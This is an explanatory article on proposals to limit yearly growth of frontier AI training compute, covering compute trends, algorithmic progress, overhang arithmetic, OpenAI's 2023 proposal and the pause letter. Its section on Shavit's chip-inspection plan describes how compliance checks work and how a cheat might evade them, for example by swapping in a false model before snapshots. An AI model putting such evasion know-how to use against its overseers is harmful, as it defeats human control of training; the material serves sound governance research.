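# Proposals to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI compute: origins and reception

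## What limiting yearly compute growth means

Proposals to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI compute would restrict how much the largest AI training runs could grow each year. Training is the process in which an AI model adjusts its internal numbers to fit an enormous body of text and other data, and compute is the amount of calculation this takes. The compute used in the largest runs has grown roughly fourfold or fivefold a year since about 2010, and the models have become more capable. Under a limit, the runs would still grow, but more slowly. In February 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to slow the growth of compute. Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) instead discussed slowing the growth of capability, meaning what the models can do. Compute and capability are different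 quantities, so a limit on one may do little to slow the other.

### Compute and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators use training compute, gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest that outsiders have been able to estimate, would take 100,000 of those chips roughly half a year at full speed.

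There is less agreement on which compute to count than on the unit. Developers pre-train a model on a large general dataset, then refine it in shorter stages called post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later stages usually add about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. This was already a problem in 2024 and has become a bigger one since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before answering. A cap on pre-training compute alone would limit neither of these.

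*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) goes further and argues that laws based on pre-training scale may become less effective just as new sources of capability appear. Part of its evidence was press reporting that several companies' latest large training runs had disappointed them. Compute has kept growing since then, so the limit Caputo feared has not stopped scaling. But his concern that these laws may miss capability from other sources does not depend on pre-training reaching a limit.

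"Frontier" also has two meanings. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, defined it by size in its 2024 study of the trend, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the British government's definition, which is based on ability and covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The two definitions usually cover the same models but can differ, so a rule about growth "at the frontier" has to specify which one it uses.

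### How fast compute grows

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period.

The estimate of 5x yearly growth depends somewhat on which models and years are counted. It applies to language models, which are the focus of most proposals. For frontier models of all kinds, Epoch AI's 2024 study found growth of 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, but only about 4.2x after 2018. The post-2018 rate excludes two unusual game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and drops to 3.3x if they are included.

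The growth rate could also fall without any rule. Developers have scaled up by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. Money is another constraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and gives projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. It also cites analyses which suggest that the present rate could continue until around 2030 without reaching hard limits on chips or energy, which would mean runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. The burden and benefits of a growth cap depend on how fast compute would grow without it.

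On one measure, capability has grown more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared, while compute has kept growing at the same rate. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single capability index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the same years, Epoch AI fits a single trend of 5x a year to compute.

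### Better algorithms and effective compute

Better algorithms are much of the explanation, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The term "effective compute" means training compute adjusted for these improvements. If a new method needs half the operations for the same result, a training run of the same size counts as twice the effective compute.

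Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast algorithms improve, using more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of adjustable parameters, N, and its quantity of training data, D. They then added a term that increases the effective values of N and D by a constant percentage each year. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, so growth in effective N and D can be converted into growth in effective compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which means effective compute grows just under 3x a year.

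That estimate is very uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to yearly rates of about 64x to 1.5x. The estimate also covers only pre-training, and its data stop before reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one capability scale built from 38 benchmarks (standardised tests) and estimated how much less compute each year's models needed to reach a given point on it. Its central estimate is 6x less a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much capability extra compute adds, which the paper could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices instead and found that the cost of a given benchmark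 performance falls 5x to 10x a year. Cheaper hardware and competition account for part of that fall. Excluding them leaves about 3x, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog essay revised in February 2026.

The outlier is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates that the compute needed to match an ability some model already has may fall about 60-fold each year. The estimate rests partly on subjective weights and is little guide to how fast the frontier itself moves. But if it is even roughly right, developers far below a growth cap's limit could match last year's best models with small training runs.

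A rate of 3x a year is reasonable and fairly conservative for calculations. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and scored higher on a range of benchmarks. No cap on the growth of training compute would have prevented that improvement.

### Five kinds of rule

A growth cap is one of several rules proposed for the largest training runs, and their names are easy to mix up.

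| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cap | A run larger than last year's limit multiplied by a set factor | Any number of runs under the limit; better algorithms; use of finished models |
| Compute ceiling | A run above a stated amount of compute, whether the amount is fixed or changes on a schedule | The same, below the ceiling |
| Compute threshold | Crossing a stated amount without reporting, testing or taking other required steps | Runs of any size, once the developer has taken those steps |
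| Pause | All training above some level, for a set time or until certain conditions hold | Training below that level |
| Capability threshold | Going ahead without further safeguards once a model reaches a measured level of ability | Any amount of compute while the model stays below that level, or once the safeguards are in place |

Some other compute rules resemble growth caps. A compute ceiling that doubles every January is effectively a growth cap. A compute threshold can also move, and Heim and Koessler describe one that automatically tracks the largest model in existence, or sits at a tenth of its size. Such a threshold doesn't slow developers, because it rises as they build larger models. Heim and Koessler see compute thresholds, including those governments have written into law, as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

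People worry about capability, but rules are written about compute mainly because a developer can work out a run's compute before starting it. A data-centre operator can also check the figure. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, forecasts of their results are unreliable, and a company can choose tests that make its model look weaker than it is. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as the better guide to risk but compute as easier to measure, so they want to use compute to pick out models and capability to decide what happens to them.

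OpenAI's May 2023 idea of limiting how much capability can grow each year fits none of the five rows. It would need a scale that measures how much more capable one model is than another, and an agreed test to place each new model on it. Indexes like Epoch AI's are a start, but nobody designed them for setting a legal limit.

### A worked example

This example starts with a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 and the largest run in Epoch's list of key findings. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the estimate in September 2025, so it is at least that old. Companies mostly don't publish these numbers, so larger runs may well exist. The growth rates matter more here than the starting point.

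If the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows 5x a year, it reaches 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year, 1.25 × 10²⁸ after two and about 6 × 10²⁸ after three, which is 125 times the starting size. Under a cap of 2x a year, it reaches only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years and takes about seven years, or seven doublings, to grow 125-fold. The cap therefore delays that level of raw compute by about four years.

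If algorithms also improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year without the cap (5 × 3) and 6x a year with it (2 × 3). Three uncapped years give an increase of 15³, or about 3,400-fold. Under the cap, the same increase takes about four and a half years, so the delay shrinks from four years to about eighteen months. With the 6x algorithmic rate from the 2025 estimate, it shrinks to about thirteen months.

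The same 2025 paper can be used to make a rough estimate of how a cap would affect capability. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling adds about 0.12 units on their scale, while better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. Growth of 5x a year then gives about 0.57 units, close to the 0.55 they observe at the frontier, and a 2x cap gives about 0.41. On these numbers, cutting compute growth from 5x to 2x a year would reduce the yearly gain in capability by a little over a quarter. Their range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the actual reduction could be a good deal larger or smaller. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, regulators would have to cut the permitted run to a third of its size every year to keep effective compute constant.

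All this assumes that the cap would not change how fast algorithms improve, but it might. Algorithmic research depends on experiments, which use compute. Research and development already takes the bulk of AI companies' compute spending, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a limit on the single largest run would not restrict it. A company that could not use its chips for one giant run might use them for thousands of small ones and find better methods sooner. It might also learn less about what works at very large scale. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

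The unused chips create another problem called compute overhang, which is hardware that accumulates during a restriction and allows a sudden jump in training compute when it ends. After three years, the capped run in the example is about sixteen times smaller than the uncapped one. If developers had kept buying hardware as before, they could close much of that gap in one step when the rule lapsed.

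### Why some people want slower growth

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that slower growth leaves more time. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people see what the systems do, lets the economy adjust and lets governments write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. It also thought a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from human-level systems to far more capable ones, would be easier to make safe. Testing takes time too, and safeguards for one generation of models are easier to work out if the next is not already in training. The time available could shrink sharply once AI does a large part of AI research, since each improvement would then help to produce the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the possibility that decades of progress could happen in years, though the experts it draws on disagree widely. In one pilot study,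 AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, progress equal to that of 2018–2024 would happen within two years, and practised general forecasters gave 8%. If AI did start to speed up its own development, the 3x yearly improvement in algorithms in the example would begin to rise, and a cap on compute alone would slow progress less each year.

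## Research on computing power as a policy lever, 2015 to early 2023

The earliest calls to regulate advanced AI hardly mentioned computing power. Between 2015 and early 2023, a small number of researchers worked out why governments might find it easier to control than any other part of AI development, and how inspectors could check companies' use of it. They did not propose limiting how fast computing power could grow.

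### Altman's 2015 posts

Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published two blog posts on machine intelligence in early 2015. *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and *Machine intelligence, part 2* explained what he thought governments should do about it. Dataconomy covered his views on 6 March in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

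Altman wanted a new agency to watch for groups building such systems. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond a certain point, the rules might also require developers to work on computers with no network connection, submit parts of their code to outside review and have a person approve each round of software self-improvement. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

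Altman's proposed rules concerned what AI systems could do. He mentioned computing power only in a footnote, as one way to guess when superhuman AI might arrive. His rule on self-improvement came closest to a speed limit, because software could improve itself no faster than people approved each step. But he didn't specify a rate, and he wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible.

Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts. Amodei later co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute and now runs the AI company Anthropic.

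### Agreements between developers

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of its principles. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

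The clause did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI. A project that gained OpenAI's staff and computers might well have finished sooner, although with one fewer rival it would have had less reason to cut corners. Until the clause took effect, the Charter also required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI mentioned the clause again in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which also raised the idea of limiting compute growth.

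OpenAI's newer principles do not repeat the promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) found when comparing the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Three OpenAI researchers studied the racing problem more formally. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer a careful industry but each gains by cutting corners. In their model, a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and "defects" if it doesn't. Let *a* be its payoff if both companies cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only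 the other does, and *d* if neither does. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other cooperating, then cooperation makes sense when:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With made-up payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, a company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. If *c*, the payoff for cheating a careful rival, rises from 3 to 5, no amount of trust is enough to justify cooperating. Cooperation then depends on changing the payoffs, for example through legal liability or regulation.

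Askell and colleagues wanted companies to keep competing on research and development and to agree only on safety investment. They admitted that it might be unclear whether a company was keeping such an agreement, since there is no sharp line between enough safety work and too little. A numerical limit on training compute would provide a sharp line, but it would also require rivals to agree on the pace of research, which Askell and colleagues left to competition.

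Most people who study industry self-regulation think the US nuclear industry's own inspection body has worked better than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

### Measuring training compute

*AI and compute*, which Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018, made compute a quantity that people could track. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold rise.

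"AI and Compute" estimated training compute in two ways. When a model's paper gave enough detail, the estimate was the number of operations needed to process one training example, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, it was the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

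In a 2018 guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey argued that experiments would quickly become unaffordable if compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had reported. Heim estimated in 2021 that compute was doubling every 6.2 months, more slowly than OpenAI had found. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend, and separated ordinary models from a group of very large ones that began to appear in late 2015.

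| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and compute* | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | About 10x |
| Lyzhov (2021), cited by Sevilla and colleagues | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | About 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | About 2.3x |

AlphaGo Zero probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. OpenAI's series ended with it, while Lyzhov started from it and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the gap to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. Their own estimate for the largest models rests on 16 systems, which they chose partly by intuition.

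A cap of 3x a year would have cut the growth rate OpenAI reported by more than two-thirds, but it would not have restricted the largest models if they grew at the rate estimated in 2022. Nobody was proposing a cap at the time. OpenAI responded to its figures by urging people to start work on safety and malicious use, and in a later update it suggested more public funding for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive.

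### Why compute is easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the argument its standard form, which is that compute is detectable, excludable (governments can prevent particular people from getting it), quantifiable and produced by few suppliers. Most of this argument had appeared in print by mid-2018.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that improvements in algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". Two months earlier, Hwang had argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that hardware and its production are "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than the software and data used in AI. Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in late 2017. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which Nvidia relied on for many of its high-performance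 chips, had 59% of the market for making chips under contract in 2016.

Hwang also described exclusion in practice, though the idea predates his paper. The United States already required a government review, which could block the sale, before companies could export computers above certain speeds to certain countries.

He warned that this control might not last, because new methods could reduce the compute that AI needs, and worries about access to hardware might push researchers to find them. This was an early version of the problem that better algorithms pose for a growth cap.

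In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues noted that experts still disagreed about how much large amounts of computing power mattered to AI progress. They were interested in hardware as a way to check companies' claims. Secure chips could support a promise about privacy, for example, and the distribution of computing power could affect who was able to check such claims. They also pointed out that checking a system might take much less compute than training it.

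### The export controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce barred the sale of high-performance chips to China. Its reasons were not specific to AI and included concern that the chips might help China develop weapons against the United States or commit human rights abuses. The controls showed that a government was willing to use access to compute as a policy tool, and that the small number of suppliers gave it a way to do so.

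They also showed that restricting chips is an imprecise policy. The same chip can train a medical model or a model for cyberattacks, and an outside observer can't tell which from the hardware, so the government blocked both uses.

The controls restricted who could buy chips but did not limit the size of a training run, so American companies could keep scaling up as fast as they could afford to. Epoch AI's single trend of 5x a year from 2020 shows no obvious break at the time of the controls.

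Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that the United States and China might be able to prevent or reverse such restrictions if they could agree on acceptable uses for the chips and verify that Chinese companies kept to them.

### Shavit's plan for checking training runs

Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, published his plan in March 2023. It was meant to work even against a government that wanted to cheat without getting caught. He compared the problem to nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The Chinchilla of his title is a language model. His plan has five main steps:

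1. **Register the chips.** Governments monitor the factories that can make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. A shared directory records who owns each chip, and owners update it when they resell one.
2. **Take snapshots.** At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the AI model that the chip is holding. It saves a "hash" of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The timing has to be random, or a cheat could swap in a false model just before each snapshot.
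3. **Keep records.** The developer stores a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. **Inspect a sample.** Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved fingerprints.
5. **Match the records.** The developer has to show which training run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors repeat short segments of that run on computers both sides trust, which keeps the developer's data private. If the results match, they can check the run's total compute and other features against the rules.

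Inspectors need to find only one chip that holds evidence of the training run. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such evidence, the chance of missing the run after inspecting *s* chips is roughly (1 − *q*)ˢ. *q* depends on the share of chips the run used and the chance that each of them saved a snapshot.

A company that owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 49,000 of them to secretly complete a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 49,000 would have saved at least one, so almost half of the company's chips would hold evidence of the run. Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which would need only about 120 chips, would take around 24,300 inspections a year.

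Shavit estimated that checking worldwide for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, with ten million faster chips in use, would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit's calculations guarantee detection only for runs at least twice the size of the legal limit. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, and a run that goes slightly over leaves almost no time for that. Shavit thought small violations would matter less, because a model's performance improves slowly with extra compute. He said inspectors could also test for half the limit, which would require more inspections. A growth cap would probably need this stricter test, because if the permitted run size doubles each year, a run at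 twice the limit is a full year ahead of schedule.

The plan had larger gaps, and Shavit described it as a set of problems to solve. The biggest was matching the records, because researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of proving how someone trained a model. Committing to the data in advance would help, but he saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning that generates its data during training. Companies use reinforcement learning much more heavily now than in 2023.

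Controlling the chips would be difficult because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features. There was also no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once someone had trained a model illegally, they could copy it without detection and run it on ordinary graphics cards.

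### No earlier proposal to limit growth

None of these works proposes limiting yearly growth in compute or capability, though someone may have proposed it elsewhere before 2023. Altman asked for observation, safeguards and human approval of self-improvement. Under the Charter, one company would have dropped out of the race in certain conditions. Hwang's policy options were export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmaking and technical standards. Askell and colleagues suggested correcting misconceptions about AI, sharing research problems, allowing more oversight and rewarding companies that followed safety standards.

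Shavit's scheme could have supported a yearly growth limit. Inspectors would compare a training run's compute with a stated limit, which could rise each year. He also encouraged companies to announce which rules they would follow if they could trust their competitors to do the same. But the rules he listed were requirements to report large runs, bans or approval for dangerous ones, and compulsory safety changes to finished models. His paper did not include the idea of limiting the growth of compute, which OpenAI had suggested a month before it came out.

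## OpenAI's sentence on compute growth and the pause letter, February to April 2023

OpenAI suggested limiting compute growth in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of its plans published in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. In a single sentence, it wrote that "at some point, it may be important" for developers to have outsiders review their plans before training begins, and for the most advanced developers "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, quoted the whole sentence in an open letter to support a much stricter proposal.

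### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI did not specify a rate for the limit, or a date or event that would bring it into force. It did not name the most advanced developers or explain how anyone would check that they complied. It described an agreement among companies and gave governments no role in it.

It is also unclear which compute OpenAI meant. "Compute used for creating new models" could mean the compute used in each training run, or all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments. A limit on the total would be much tighter, because it would also cover the smaller runs that a cap on the largest run would not restrict.

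OpenAI used the words "at some point" and "may" only for the review before training and the limit on compute growth, and was firmer about its other proposals. It thought it important that companies like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and it promised more detail later that year. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release or withdraw one from use. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, which in practice would mean a compute threshold with a duty to report.

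Near the end of the post, OpenAI argued that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It thought an AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the changes began slowly, they would probably come fast in the final stages. Slowing down might be necessary, in OpenAI's view, even if researchers had already solved the technical safety problems, because society would need time to adapt.

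An agreed limit on compute growth is one way to arrange such a slowdown, but it would do little to slow an AI that improves its own algorithms.

### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He compared OpenAI's post to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps selling oil in the meantime. He thought OpenAI's promises were good, but objected that it neither apologised for having sped up AI development nor planned to stop.

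He mainly argued that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline". Each one moves the field forward, so dangerous systems arrive sooner and safety researchers have less time to prepare. He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. If that was right, researchers had lost twelve of their twenty years, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

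OpenAI had argued that releasing models one after another lets society adjust gradually. Alexander replied that a developer who really wanted this would release a model, wait until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and GPT-4 was on the way.

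He then guessed at the reasoning behind moving fast now and slowing down later:

- **The race.** Careful developers have a lead over careless ones and can spend it only once. They should save it for the period just before dangerous AI, when there are better models to study.
- **Compute.** Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so later progress has to come from compute, which grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion. If researchers leave the easy improvements undiscovered, a clever AI might find them all at once.
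- **The fire alarm.** Some frightening accident will eventually persuade everyone that AI is dangerous. It would be better for that to happen five years before the worst systems arrive than five months before.

The compute argument matters most for a growth cap because it rests on the premise that the supply of compute limits later progress, and a cap would tighten that limit. But it is also an argument for using up algorithmic improvements quickly, and a compute cap does not limit those improvements.

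Alexander doubted all three. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so racing had not produced a lasting lead. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty to do with existing models. And the plan would work only if the companies that were racing became cautious later, when caution would hurt them most.

Alexander still thought people should welcome the post and hold OpenAI to it. He asked for firmer conditions on the Charter's promise to help a rival project, including who would decide when it applied, and set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it. The sentence on compute growth needed such conditions even more, since the Charter at least described a typical trigger for its promise. Alexander guessed that OpenAI's passage on audits and compute growth might refer to ARC Evals, a new project working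 on ways to test the safety of AI models.

### "That point is now"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. After quoting OpenAI's sentence, the institute added, "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose it if the developers could not arrange it quickly.

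But OpenAI had suggested slower growth, while the institute asked for none, equivalent to a cap with a yearly growth factor of one. The institute left OpenAI's other idea, independent review before training, for developers and outside experts to work out during the six months. They were to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

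The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, according to Fortune (2023). Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio signed it, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the research institute he founded. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The text leaked before its planned release and pranksters added some false names, so the institute had to tighten its checks.

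### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

The letter based the pause on capability, but nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. Two days after the letter's release, the institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute was a good proxy for power and that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. In the same document, it described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", treating "larger" and "more powerful" as equivalent.

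The pause letter did not suggest a compute threshold, and choosing one would have been difficult because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. One outside estimate from 2023 puts it at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a later one at about 2 × 10²⁵. If compute grows 5x a year, the difference equals about two and a half months of growth, nearly half the length of the proposed pause.

| | OpenAI's sentence | The pause letter |
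|---|---|---|
| Limit | Slower growth in compute, at no stated rate | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Start | "At some point" | Immediately |
| Duration | Not stated | At least six months |
| Who acts | The most advanced developers, by agreement | All AI labs, or governments if the labs don't act quickly |
| Verification | Not mentioned | Required, but with no method |
| Afterwards | Growth continues at the agreed rate | Training resumes, ideally under new safety rules |

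Shavit's inspection plan, published the same month, needed security features that many chips lacked and a reliable method, which nobody had worked out, for matching records to training runs. In practice, the pause would therefore have relied on public promises.

The institute also did not say what should happen if the safety rules were unfinished after six months. It admitted that its wider proposals would take longer, and it hoped the pause would build the political will for them. OpenAI's version would not have stopped training, so it did not need to say how a pause would end.

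### How companies and researchers replied

On the day the letter became public, Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. In mid-April, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Altman agreed that developers should be careful but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, OpenAI was already doing roughly what the letter asked, at least for a while.

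Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, thought the proposed pause would constrain almost no lab except OpenAI. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) pointed out that most labs couldn't have trained a model larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. They could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then feel pressure to train an even larger model than it had planned. The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry about other countries catching up by saying that six months was too short for that. It may have been right, but six months is also too short for much safety work.

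The letter's first reference was a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who said that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and neglected the people AI was already harming. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both and had supported laws against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted a compute ceiling that would fall over time.

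Piper wanted AI development to slow down but had no strong view on whether people should sign the letter. She preferred outside audits of each new generation of models to a one-time pause, which she thought would be hard to enforce. Others cared more about the attention the letter drew than about the pause. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on her post, argued that the letter had made it possible for politicians and journalists to discuss AI safety without ridicule, and that this was probably worth much more than a six-month delay.

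### The overhang argument in numbers

The most common technical objection to the pause was that it would create a compute overhang. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a Twitter thread that developers would be able to train much larger models as soon as a ban ended, and that a longer ban would lead to a bigger jump. He thought AI would be safest if it improved in small steps, so that people could test safety ideas on slightly stronger models each time.

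If the compute available for the largest run grows by a factor *g* each year and a rule lets runs grow only by a factor *r*, then after *t* years developers could jump to a run (*g* ÷ *r*)ᵗ times larger than the rule allows. For a pause, *r* is 1.

If available compute grows 5x a year (*g* = 5), a six-month pause creates an overhang of about 2.2x, the square root of 5. A cap of 2x a year lets training runs grow 4x over two years while available compute grows 25x, which leaves a gap of about 6x. A growth cap therefore also creates an overhang, but more slowly than a pause.

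However, part of the 5x trend comes from longer training runs, which do not accumulate during a restriction. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, considers only hardware and estimates that the largest training systems grow about 3.55x a year. The table shows the gap at both growth rates.

| Length of restriction | Pause, 5x growth | 2x cap, 5x growth | Pause, 3.55x growth | 2x cap, 3.55x growth |
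|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2x | 1.6x | 1.9x | 1.3x |
| 1 year | 5x | 2.5x | 3.6x | 1.8x |
| 2 years | 25x | 6.3x | 13x | 3.2x |
| 3 years | 125x | 16x | 45x | 5.6x |

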